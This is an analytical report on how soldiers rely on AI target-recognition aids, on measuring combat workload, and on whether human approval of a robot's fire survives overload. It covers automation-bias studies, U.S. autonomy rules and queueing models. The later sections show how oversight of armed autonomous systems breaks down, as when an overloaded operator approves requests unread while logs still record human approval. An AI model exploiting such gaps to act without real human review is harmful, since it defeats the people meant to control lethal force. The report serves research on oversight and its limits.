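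Wang and colleagues measured reliance by how much a person's readiness to fire changed when they used the aid. People should be readier to fire on hearing "unknown" if they know it nearly always means an enemy, and should hold back if they know it often means a friend. Participants who knew the aid's reliability made this adjustment better than those who had to work it out. Participants' reliance on the aid was correlated with their trust in its answers, but not with their estimate of its reliability. The result supports telling soldiers how reliable the aid is, though people evidently don't always act on a figure they know.

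Soldiers also need the right reliability figure. Kogler's imperfect aid was "60% reliable" because it recognised 60% of friends, but a soldier who heard "unknown" needed to know how likely the target was to be an enemy. In Kogler's runs, that probability was 83%, because 10 of the 12 targets that returned "unknown" were enemies. It would have been 71% if friends and enemies had been equally common. In a town full of residents without transponders, "unknown" would be almost no help in identifying enemies. A reliability figure from a test range could therefore mislead a soldier using the aid in a crowded street.

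### Is a bad aid worse than none?

Designers often cite a 2005 estimate by Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled earlier experiments and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Chen notes that people often ignored alerts below that level, and that Wickens and Dixon's own experiments concerned drone displays. Chen chose 60% reliability to make the effects of imperfect alerts stand out.

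Neither of the Army's experiments is a clean test of the estimate. Chen's second experiment had no runs without an aid, so it can't show whether the 60% aids were worse than no aid. Kogler's 60% aid clearly beat no aid, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate, because Kogler's 60% covers only friends and the estimate counts all of an aid's answers. If "unknown" is the right answer for an enemy, Kogler's aid was right about 13 of every 15 targets, or 87%, which is well above the limit.

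A universal limit is unlikely in any case, for a reason that follows from the theory. Suppose a soldier's own judgement has one d′, the aid has another, and their errors are independent. Someone who weighs the two kinds of evidence perfectly would reach:

d′ together = √(d′ soldier² + d′ aid²)

Kogler's soldiers had a d′ of 1.2 without an aid, and the aids in Chen's second experiment had a d′ of about 0.8. A soldier and an aid with these values would reach a combined d′ of about 1.44 if the soldier gave the aid the right weight. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, the soldier's share of correct decisions would rise from 73% to 76%. The gain is smaller if the aid gives only a yes or no, but it can't fall below zero. A poor aid does harm only when people give it the wrong weight or when attending to it takes time from other tasks. The harm depends on the person, the other tasks and which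 errors the aid makes.

The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure when enemies are rare. In the town with 10 enemies among 100 objects, software that never gave an alert would be right 90% of the time but miss every enemy.

People don't weigh the evidence perfectly. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that indicated how certain it was and had a d′ of 3, which means it would be right 93% of the time by itself if both kinds of target were equally common. They underused it, so they performed about as badly as the least efficient models predicted and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

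People can also rely on an aid too much. Kogler describes a 2001 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of Fort Sill, Oklahoma, with an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was poor, and seemed hardly to notice how reliable it was. So the 70% estimate is a useful warning that a weak aid can do harm, but an aid that meets it won't necessarily help.

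### Advice that people accept too easily

Automation bias is relying too much on an aid, either by acting on its wrong advice or by failing to act because it gave none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use the term only for the first error and call the second complacency. They studied both when an aid fails for the first time after a long run of correct answers.

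Most experiments on automation bias have been small, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

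People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew a little and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often when they had done well in the practice rounds.

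Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the civilians in both sets of rates the paper gives (14% against 23%, and 6.5% against 11.6%). The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

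Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree, but differences in skill could explain part of the result more simply. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. Civilians who were guessing had less reason to ignore the adviser than cadets who could identify the aircraft themselves. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and earned a little course credit for it. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record is harder to explain by skill alone, so it is better evidence of sound judgement.

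None of these participants was under fire or doing a second task, but the survey shows that many people give up their own answer within seconds when an adviser they know almost nothing about disagrees. Time pressure and difficult targets made this more likely, and soldiers in a firefight face both.

### Real systems and scripted mistakes

In the experiments by Chen, Kogler and Horowitz, the researchers decided beforehand how often the aid would be wrong. Chen's belt buzzed according to a script, and Kogler preset the answers in the headset. Their results show how people treat an aid with a given error rate, not how accurate target-recognition software was in 2003 or is now, so better software doesn't make them out of date.

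Better software may make some of the problems worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A soldier who has seen 200 correct alerts has little reason to check the next one. The US military already uses AI to show commanders possible targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Maven Smart System did so extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, completing in minutes work that had taken hours or days.

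The Patriot air-defence system made such errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The system is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, but its automated tracking and its friend-or-foe identification both failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice also favoured the automated settings, so the crews trusted the system partly because of how their organisation had taught them to work. A more sceptical operator would have had to go against that practice with very little time to decide.

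As in the example of the town, the problem was worse because enemies were rare. Coalition aircraft flew many thousands of missions over Iraq, while Iraq fired comparatively few ballistic missiles. Even a system that very seldom mistook an aircraft for a missile would have had many chances to do so.

Fifteen years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Training operators only to doubt their software would help prevent accidents like the Patriot's but could make mistakes like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

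## Can workload be measured during a mission and acted on?

In Chen's second experiment, the students who found it hardest to divide their attention seemed to rely most on a faulty aid when they were busiest. Software that detected these moments could take over some of the work, for example by driving the robot or passing its pictures to another soldier. This is called adaptive automation, which takes on more or less work according to the person's measured load.

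Measuring workload during a mission and acting on it takes several steps. A sensor records something that changes with mental load, and software corrects the reading for the person's normal state. A classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, then labels the load high or low. A rule determines what to change about the task, and the change has to improve performance. Researchers have made most of these steps work in a laboratory. The connection between high load and wrong decisions is the weakest part.

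### Signals that change with load

Rao and colleagues designed their virtual desert partly to find out which signals indicate workload. In each trial, the first red targets carried digits, three in the low-load condition and six in the high-load one. The eight participants kept the digits in mind while they shot three more red targets and walked on a treadmill for 8 seconds, then said the digits aloud. The researchers trained a classifier on seven participants and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each person had been the test case.

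They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher load estimate to a random high-load trial than to a random low-load one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for the separate signals, so the table shows ranges.

| Signal | AUC for telling high load from low |
|---|---|
| All signals together | 0.94 |
| Walking | 0.95 |
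| Speech | 0.78–0.86 |
| Heart rate and breathing | 0.56–0.64 |
| Movement of the rifle and body | 0.51–0.53 |

Participants took shorter strides and kept their feet on the ground for longer when they were remembering six digits. But the high-load trials also had a longer shooting phase, averaging 35 seconds instead of 23, and their speech samples were recitations of six digits instead of three, so the software may partly have recognised a longer list. Heart rate and breathing, which a chest strap can record almost anywhere, did little better than guessing. The walking data came from cameras that tracked reflective markers on the legs. Rao and colleagues plan to replace the cameras with motion sensors on the boots or legs, but those would provide no walking data when a soldier is standing still.

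Measuring the workload of speaking requires no new equipment if the soldier already wears a radio headset. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) estimated this workload from the loudness, pitch and speed of a person's voice in 5-second stretches. Their recordings came from 30 people who supervised simulated drones and 18 who worked beside a robot in a mock disaster response. Nobody can observe speaking workload directly, so the researchers compared their estimates with predictions from IMPRINT, the Army's workload simulation program.

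The software's estimates of speaking load hardly agreed with IMPRINT's predictions. The typical error was two to three times the average predicted value, and the overall correlations in the three main tests were between 0.04 and 0.09. Fortune and colleagues blame much of this on IMPRINT's assumption that people answered the radio on schedule, when they actually answered late or not at all. When they kept only the moments at which the prediction and the microphone agreed about whether the person was speaking, the overall error fell to between 25% and 61%. But this excludes the worst disagreements, so it can't show how well the software tracks a person's real load. Speaking load is also an ambiguous sign of overload, because someone with too much to do may stop talking.

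Another method shines near-infrared light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen-rich blood reaches the front of the brain, which helps people plan and hold back responses. It copes better with movement than the electrode cap that Kerick and Allender's soldiers wore. In a study published in 2025, researchers used it on 24 civilians with little shooting practice, who fired a laser pistol at hostile silhouettes in a simulated office and spared friendly ones. The 12 poorer shots had 26% more oxygen-rich blood in that area than the 12 better shots, although both groups took about the same time to finish.

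This suggests that less skilled shooters work harder for the same result. It doesn't show that the sensor can detect when a particular shooter is overloaded, because the study didn't vary the load. Eight of the better shooters were men, compared with four of the less skilled ones, which may also have affected the readings. The analysis also treated the four readings from each person almost as if they came from four different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

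### Correcting for the individual

A reading means little without a baseline, because bodies differ and because the signals respond to more than thinking. Pupils widen with mental effort, for example, but they widen far more in the dark. Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, set out a correction for this, which they tested at Tufts University:

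1. The participant wears a virtual-reality headset whose screen goes from black to white in 18 steps while a camera measures the pupil. The software fits a curve that predicts that person's pupil size at any brightness.
2. During a task, it subtracts the predicted size from the measured one. The remainder should reflect mental effort.
3. It smooths the remainder, squares it and smooths it again, so that large changes stand out.
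4. In a five-minute practice task that gets steadily harder, it sets a personal threshold, which is the average of these values plus two standard deviations.
5. During the mission, it checks every 30 seconds whether the highest recent value is above the threshold. If so, it counts the person's load as high.

Squaring removes the sign, so a pupil narrower than predicted counts as effort just as a wider one does. Any lasting error in the brightness curve would therefore look like high load. The headset also controls all the light that reaches the eye, but a soldier who steps from a sunlit street into a dark house would need a device that measures the light at the eye and a curve that still holds after a night without sleep.

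The threshold was hard to set even in the laboratory. In three of the 24 pairs, neither person's readings ever crossed it. In the 13 pairs the researchers analysed, the robots spent 80% of the time behaving as if someone was overloaded. Readings should rarely cross a threshold two standard deviations above the average, but the system took the highest value in each check and reacted if either person's reading crossed it.

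### Wrist sensors at a military exercise

In 2026, researchers used workload sensors during Valiant Shield, a large US exercise in the Pacific. U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) describes how Sandro Scielzo, a researcher from an industry partner, fitted wrist sensors at Andersen Air Force Base in Guam to battle managers, who direct a base's defence. The sensors recorded skin conductivity, heart rate variability, movement and temperature. Scielzo's colleague Anthony Nguyen did similar work with F-35 pilots in Japan.

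The researchers wanted to know whether they could record workload at all in such a setting, and they could. Because the room in Guam was classified, engineers had to remove the device's wireless parts and connect it by cable. Scielzo saw the estimated workload jump when battle managers talked and moved items on a screen while other people spoke to them. Wickens's model predicts interference between speaking and listening because both use words.

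The exercise did not show that the workload estimates were accurate or that they improved anyone's decisions. An industry team had built the classifier on data from pilots, and U.S. Pacific Command does not report a test of it on battle managers, the number of participants or an error rate. The published account supports only the claim that the sensors can record data from people working indoors during realistic missions, although Maj. Robert Pluneda, a safety chief and physiologist at the base in Japan, said the research proved that workload can be measured objectively in such missions.

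Scielzo observed that as the scenarios got harder, teams rated their workload higher, but their cohesion and performance rose too. This also complicates the case for adaptive automation, because software that took work away whenever load increased might have interrupted teams that were coping well.

### Does high load give away a wrong decision?

Commanders care about load mainly because it leads to mistakes, but the signals Rao and colleagues used to detect high load were much worse at predicting errors. The signals predicted whether a participant would shoot flawlessly in the loaded part of a trial or make an error, such as hitting a target of the wrong colour, with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. If the readings follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, an alarm set to catch half of the flawed trials would also sound on about 39% of the flawless ones. An alarm for high load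 set to catch half of the high-load trials would sound on only about 1% of the low-load ones.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, tried to tell from brain activity whether a person's decision was correct. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supported the study. Twenty-three people wore an electrode cap and a headset that showed the view from a drone. A marker locked on to one object at a time for up to 2.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button to classify it as a target or not. The high-workload sessions used a darker scene, which made it harder to see but added no extra task. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78%, and average response time rose from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds.

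A classifier then used the brain signals from before each response to predict whether the response would be correct. In the dark scenes it was right 61.4% of the time. Baker and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but always predicting "correct" would have scored 78%, because participants were right that often. More informatively, the classifier recognised 65% of the correct decisions and 46% of the wrong ones.

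Among 1,000 decisions in the dark, about 225 would be wrong. The classifier would flag about 104 of those, along with about 273 correct decisions, so 28% of its warnings would be correct. Flagging decisions at random would give 22%. The classifier's d′ is about 0.3, roughly the same as the d′ implied by the AUC of 0.58 for Rao and colleagues' prediction of shooting errors. In the daylight scenes, the classifier caught only 12% of the wrong decisions, probably because participants made too few mistakes for it to learn from.

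Weak signals can still be useful when combined across several people. Baker and colleagues simulated teams by combining the recorded answers of 2 to 16 participants and weighting each vote by the classifier's estimate of how likely it was to be right. They concentrated on objects that split the team evenly, because simple majorities in the largest teams were already right 94% to 99% of the time. In the dark scenes, the weights settled 57% of the ties correctly in teams of two and 88% in teams of 16. In daylight, they settled only about 10% correctly in teams of eight. Coin tosses would have settled half correctly, so the weights must have systematically favoured the wrong answer, and a commander would do better without such a system in good light.

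The 88% is also higher than one person's signal would suggest. If 16 people each gave independent evidence with a d′ of 0.3, the weights should settle a little over 70% of ties correctly. The weights may reflect something the team members had in common, such as whether the object was a target, since participants disagreed more about targets than about other objects.

Asking people how sure they were worked better than reading their brain signals. Weighting votes by stated confidence settled 99% of ties correctly in teams of 16 in the dark, and 94% in teams of eight in daylight. Baker and colleagues argue that the brain signal is still useful because it comes before the person answers. However, their analysis cut off each recording a tenth of a second before the response, and a live system can't know when the response will come. They also removed eye-movement traces by hand after the sessions.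 Nobody has yet shown that a warning based on brain signals would reach a soldier in time to stop a shot.

### Changing the task

The case for acting on workload is much older than these sensors. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested 16 young adults who each supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. Participants identified targets in the drone's pictures, helped the robot past obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for units that changed position. The researchers treated missed changes on the map as the sign of overload and used no body sensors.

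Halfway through an adaptive mission, the software checked whether the participant had noticed at least half of the changes so far. If not, a target-recognition program took over identifying the drone's targets. In the fixed condition, the program turned on at the halfway point for everyone, and in the manual condition it stayed off.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
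| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign, second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Rated workload | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid clearly beat no aid. Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that the adaptive aid beat the fixed one. They report a 54% gain in noticed changes, but the rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is a gain of 35%. Adapting to the person can't explain most of that gain, because in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions the program came on at the same point and gave the same help as in the fixed missions. Chance or the participants' expectations may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show which.

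To find out whether the timing of help matters, researchers need a comparison group that gets as much help, but at times unrelated to its own workload. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, came close to this design with drone supervisors. The level of automation changed with the person's performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, though the first group had more changes of level.

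Ruff and colleagues recommended a stricter design called yoking, in which one person's heart, breathing, skin and eye readings switch the automation on and off, and another person gets the same schedule whatever their own readings show. If both perform equally well, matching the automation to a person's own readings gave no benefit. Fairclough, Venables and Tattersall had already set up this design with 30 people in *The Use of Autonomic Measures for Biocybernetic Adaptation*.

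The Tufts experiment had no such group. Two people and two robots kept a simulated space station running for 10 minutes while 24 power tubes were damaged one after another. A robot could repair a tube only if a person switched it off first. The people also had to mark rock formations on a map, a task the robots couldn't help with. Normally the robots patrolled and announced which wing of the station had a damaged tube. When the pupil readings indicated high workload, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact one, waited beside it and reminded people that it was ready.

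Each pair worked with both kinds of robot, in varying order. With the adaptive robots, pairs on average repaired 8.5 tubes instead of 4.5, lost 9.2 instead of 12.2, and finished with a station health score of 48 instead of 37. They also placed more rock formations correctly (20.2 against 16.6), but chance could explain that difference. The results cover only 13 of the 24 pairs. Faults in the robots or headsets spoiled eight sessions, and three pairs never crossed the threshold, so they had no adaptive robots to compare.

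A robot that says exactly what is broken and waits for help is evidently more useful than one that only names the wing. The robots were in this mode 80% of the time, so the experiment gives little evidence that measuring workload made the difference. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots that always stayed in this mode would have done worse, because a waiting robot can't look for new damage. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

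*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports the closest test with soldiers, though the test used no sensors to decide when to help them. Two teams of 14 US soldiers each fought ten simulated ground missions over five days, with every squad of seven running one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers to events that might call for a change of task and let them trade tasks, for instance from driving a robot to watching the surroundings of another vehicle.

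Mullins and Fiore scored each soldier's "cognitive efficiency", which compares the team's mission time with the soldier's own workload rating. Zero is average, and a positive score means good performance for the effort. With the aid, the mean score rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other, whose members knew each other less well. Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, but commanders gained much less. Mullins and Fiore suggest this is because commanders still had to judge each suggestion before passing it on.

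The score can rise because missions got faster or because soldiers felt less workload, and Mullins and Fiore do not report the two parts separately. Team members also share one time for each mission, so the evidence on performance comes from 20 missions. A team can save time by firing on less evidence, so a short mission doesn't mean that the gunners chose the right targets. The gunners had target-recognition software in every mission, but the study does not report whom they shot.

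### Heat, bad timing and privacy

Even a detector that works well in the laboratory would give many false alerts in the field. Skin conductivity rises with sweat, whether the cause is fear, hot weather or a run with a heavy pack, and heart rate has the same problem. The wrist device at Valiant Shield also recorded movement and temperature, which could help software allow for exertion and heat, but the battle managers wearing it were tethered by a cable, so the exercise did not really test this.

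Overload is also rare, which raises the share of alerts that are false. Suppose a soldier is overloaded in 3 of every 100 half-minute periods, about the share that the sensors recorded for the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. A detector as good as Rao and colleagues' best one, with a neutral threshold, would catch two or three of these and give about 13 false alerts, so about one alert in six would be right. False alerts do little harm if they only prompt the robot to give more detailed reports, but they matter a great deal if they take a task away from a soldier who was doing it well.

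The help can also come too late. The Tufts system used the previous 30 seconds of data to decide when to react, while soldiers in the Army's shooting experiments fired about 3 seconds after a target appeared. A system that slow can't help with a particular shot, but it could help a squad leader decide to give the robot to somebody else for the next ten minutes, which is probably the more realistic use.

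A badly chosen response to overload can make it worse. Aygun and colleagues describe a robot that stops and waits when its human partner is overloaded. The partner then has to do the robot's work as well and stays overloaded, so the robot keeps waiting. Software might also hand back more work to a soldier who has just stopped coping. In Hockey's account of effort, a person who has given up on a goal stops trying, so sensors might show low load.

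Designers could leave the decision to the soldier. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this adaptable automation, as in an aircraft's autopilot, whose level the operator can change at any time. The soldier then always knows who is doing what, but has to notice the overload and have enough attention left to act on it. The software in Mullins and Fiore's missions proposed a change and left the choice to the team. The commanders' small gains suggest that weighing such proposals takes effort.

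Soldiers may also object to being measured. At Valiant Shield, staff displayed individuals' workload on large screens during debriefings, so that everyone could match drops in a person's performance to the moments when that person was saturated. Scielzo defends the measurements as fairer than self-reports, because some people insist they are fine at their breaking point and others exaggerate minor stress. Capt. Brittnie Wedel, who wore the device while leading a team, saw great value in it. Pluneda said the goal was not to grade anyone, but U.S. Pacific Command mentions no rule against commanders doing so.

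Readings used to measure workload may also reveal illness, lack of sleep or fear. A soldier who expects them to affect a promotion has a reason to wear the sensor loosely or leave it off, which would spoil the data for everyone. A debriefing could name the overloaded post, such as gunner, and leave out the person, but everyone in a team of seven would know who held it.

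## What does human approval of a robot's fire require under combat load?

Sensors can't yet detect in time that a soldier is about to shoot the wrong person, so the main safeguard on an armed robot is still a person who must agree before it fires. This works only if that person has time to look at the target. The US Army may soon depend on this safeguard much more. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and mixed crewed and uncrewed units by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

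### What the rules leave open

The main American rule on weapons with autonomous functions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires the armed services to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's categories correspond roughly to approval and veto. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank them and choose when to fire. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, so one approval can cover several shots. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can stop it.

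Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They do not have to review semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack and target equipment rather than people. A ground robot that fires at people unless a soldier vetoes the shot would need the review, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in urgent cases. The same weapon can have both semi-autonomous and supervised modes, so human approval may be a setting rather than a limit of the machine. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

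The directive sets no limit on how many robots or requests one operator may handle, and no minimum time for a decision. Its nearest provisions require that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that the services certify operators have learned to exercise judgment. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get fresh input from the operator, but this limit on the weapon gives the operator no extra time to think. If an operator had two seconds per target, a reviewer would have to decide whether that was "appropriate".

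Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this version and the previous one for leaving unclear what an appropriate level is and who decides. A single time standard would be hard to justify, since a crew facing an incoming missile has seconds and a squad watching a parked truck may have an hour. A rule could still require the services to measure how long each kind of check takes and plan the operator's load around it.

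On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December. The memorandum calls for controllable AI systems, which people can monitor and correct as needed, but it contains no figure for the operator's load or time either. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. The Pentagon has also said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can't see what it has accepted as appropriate.

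The United Nations talks have not produced a limit either. On 21 November 2026, members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva by giving government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules at Geneva, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters).

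### How requests pile up

A limit matters because requests to fire can arrive faster than a soldier can check them. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, robots send one soldier requests at random moments, one every 20 seconds on average. The time needed to check a request varies, averaging 12 seconds. Twelve seconds is plausible for a simple check. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, found that people took 9 to 15 seconds to classify an object on a simulated radar screen using fixed rules.

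If the soldier answers requests in order, the standard model of a queue gives the average time from request to answer as:

W = S / (1 − S/A)

Here S is the average checking time and A is the average gap between requests, so S/A is the share of time the soldier is busy. If the average gap is 20 seconds, a 12-second check keeps the soldier busy 60% of the time, and W is 12/0.4, or 30 seconds. If load stretches the check to 18 seconds, the soldier is busy 90% of the time, and W is 18/0.1, or 180 seconds.

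| Average check | Soldier busy | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 60% | 30 s | 14% |
| 15 s | 75% | 60 s | 37% |
| 18 s | 90% | 180 s | 72% |
| 20 s | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

When each check takes 50% longer, the soldier takes six times as long to answer, because the longer checks keep the soldier busy 90% of the time and leave almost no time to catch up when several requests arrive together. A target that stays in view for a minute would be gone before the soldier answered in about one in seven cases with the shorter check and almost three in four with the longer one.

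The 180-second figure depends on the assumptions. If requests came exactly every 20 seconds and every check took exactly 18, no request would have to wait for an earlier one. If requests came at random but every check took the same time, the average delay would be 21 seconds with the 12-second check and 99 with the 18-second one. These are also long-run averages, and a queue this busy takes more than an hour to build up fully. In a ten-minute fight that began with no requests waiting, the average delay would be well below three minutes.

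Once the queue grows, the soldier can rush. Cutting the check back to 12 seconds restores the 30-second response time, but it gives the soldier a third less time to look than the check now needs. In the evidence-accumulation model, rushing corresponds to a lower decision threshold, which produces more friendly-fire errors and more missed threats.

A soldier can also shorten the queue by approving some requests unread. If each check takes 18 seconds, bringing the average response time back to 30 seconds would mean checking only one request every 45 seconds and approving the other 56% unread. The log would show human approval for every shot, including those at targets nobody had looked at.

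The soldier could instead ignore the same 56%, or let requests lapse as the targets disappear. Either choice would spare any friendly targets but let the enemies escape.

### Choosing which cases the person sees

Software can reduce the queue by deciding which cases most need a person. Kaza and colleagues, whose work the Canadian Department of National Defence supported, worked out how to do this when the person gets worse as the cases pile up. In their model, software examines a batch of objects, each of which is either hostile or not. It classifies some itself and refers the others to an operator, who classifies them afresh without seeing the software's opinion. The model needs these inputs:

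- the software's estimate p, for each object, of the probability that it is hostile;
- the share of hostile objects that the operator correctly calls hostile, H(w), and the share of harmless ones that the operator wrongly calls hostile, F(w), when the software refers w objects in a fixed period;
- the cost of each kind of error, and of each referral if referring has a cost.

In the experiment, correct answers and referrals cost nothing, calling a harmless object hostile cost 8 points and missing a hostile one cost 12. If the software decides by itself, it chooses whichever answer has the lower expected cost, so its expected cost is the smaller of 8(1 − p) and 12p. If it refers the object, the expected cost is:

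8(1 − p)F(w) + 12p(1 − H(w))

The referral index is the software's expected cost minus the operator's, or how much a referral lowers the expected cost. For each possible load w, the software calculates the index for every object, picks the w objects with the highest values and adds up those values. It then chooses the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that no other choice has a lower expected cost under their assumptions.

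The table below gives worked examples for three objects. An operator who followed the experiment's rules correctly would have an H of 87% and an F of 4.6%. Kaza and colleagues used a simple model of an overloaded operator, who finishes ten objects in two minutes and leaves the computer to label the rest at random. With 15 objects, the model gives an H of 75% and an F of 20%.

| Software's estimate that the object is hostile | Expected cost if software decides | If an operator with up to 10 objects decides | If an operator with 15 objects decides |
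|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.55 | 3.03 |

An object the software is unsure about is worth referring to the operator, whether or not the operator is busy. An object that is probably harmless is worth referring only if the operator has time to spare. An object that is almost certainly hostile is never worth referring, because the operator is more likely than the software to misjudge it.

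Kaza and colleagues first measured how operators cope with load. Participants had 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. They clicked on an object to see details such as its speed, altitude and weapons, then applied the rules to label it. In a second experiment, other participants shared batches of 30 objects with software that used cruder rules. The software either used the index to choose which objects to refer to participants or referred seven at random each round.

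Referral by the index led to lower error costs than blind referral, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. The statistics imply that nearly all 14 participants in the analysis did better with the index. The operators had about the same amount of work either way, since the index sent them 70 to 100 objects over 12 rounds and blind referral sent 84.

Blind referral is a weak baseline because it wastes the operator's time on objects the software was already sure about. In simulations, a third policy that always sent the same number of objects, but chose them by the index, did almost as well as the full rule. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right cases, so an army could get most of the benefit while keeping its operators' load steady.

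The participants were civilians in no danger, and they could rest between rounds. Kaza and colleagues also discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the objects. That removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment, presumably including those who coped worst, so the measured effect of load is probably too small.

A robot that needs human approval to fire couldn't use the rule unchanged, because the model lets the software make the final decision that an object is hostile, whereas under approval a person must select every target. Designers could let the software settle only the cases in which it holds fire. It would then drop the 5% object without asking and refer the other two, even though the 99% referral counts as a loss in the model. Designers would also have to reconsider the penalties for errors. With a missed threat at 12 points and a wrongly labelled object at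 8, the software calls an object hostile once its estimate passes 40%, which few commanders would accept in a street full of residents.

### What approval and veto do to an overloaded soldier

The figures from this experiment can also illustrate how approval and veto differ under load. Suppose that 10 hostile and 40 harmless objects pass in front of a robot in two minutes. The experiment's software recognised 81% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Equally accurate software would propose to fire at about 15 of the objects, eight hostile and seven harmless. An operator who needs 12 seconds per request can check ten of the 15 in that time.

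| Arrangement | Hostile objects fired at, out of 10 | Harmless objects fired at, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Software fires without supervision | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Operator has time to check every request | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Approval, operator checks 10 of 15 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Veto, operator checks 10 of 15 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Under approval, the overloaded operator lets more than half of the hostile objects go but fires at almost no harmless ones. Under veto, the robot shoots at more hostile objects than it would if the operator checked everything, but also at about eight times as many harmless ones. An operator under approval who clears the backlog by approving five requests unread gets exactly the same result as under veto. Whether the operator keeps checking requests therefore matters more than which of the two systems is used.

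The table assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's. This favors the operator, because both may mistake a man with a shovel for an armed one.

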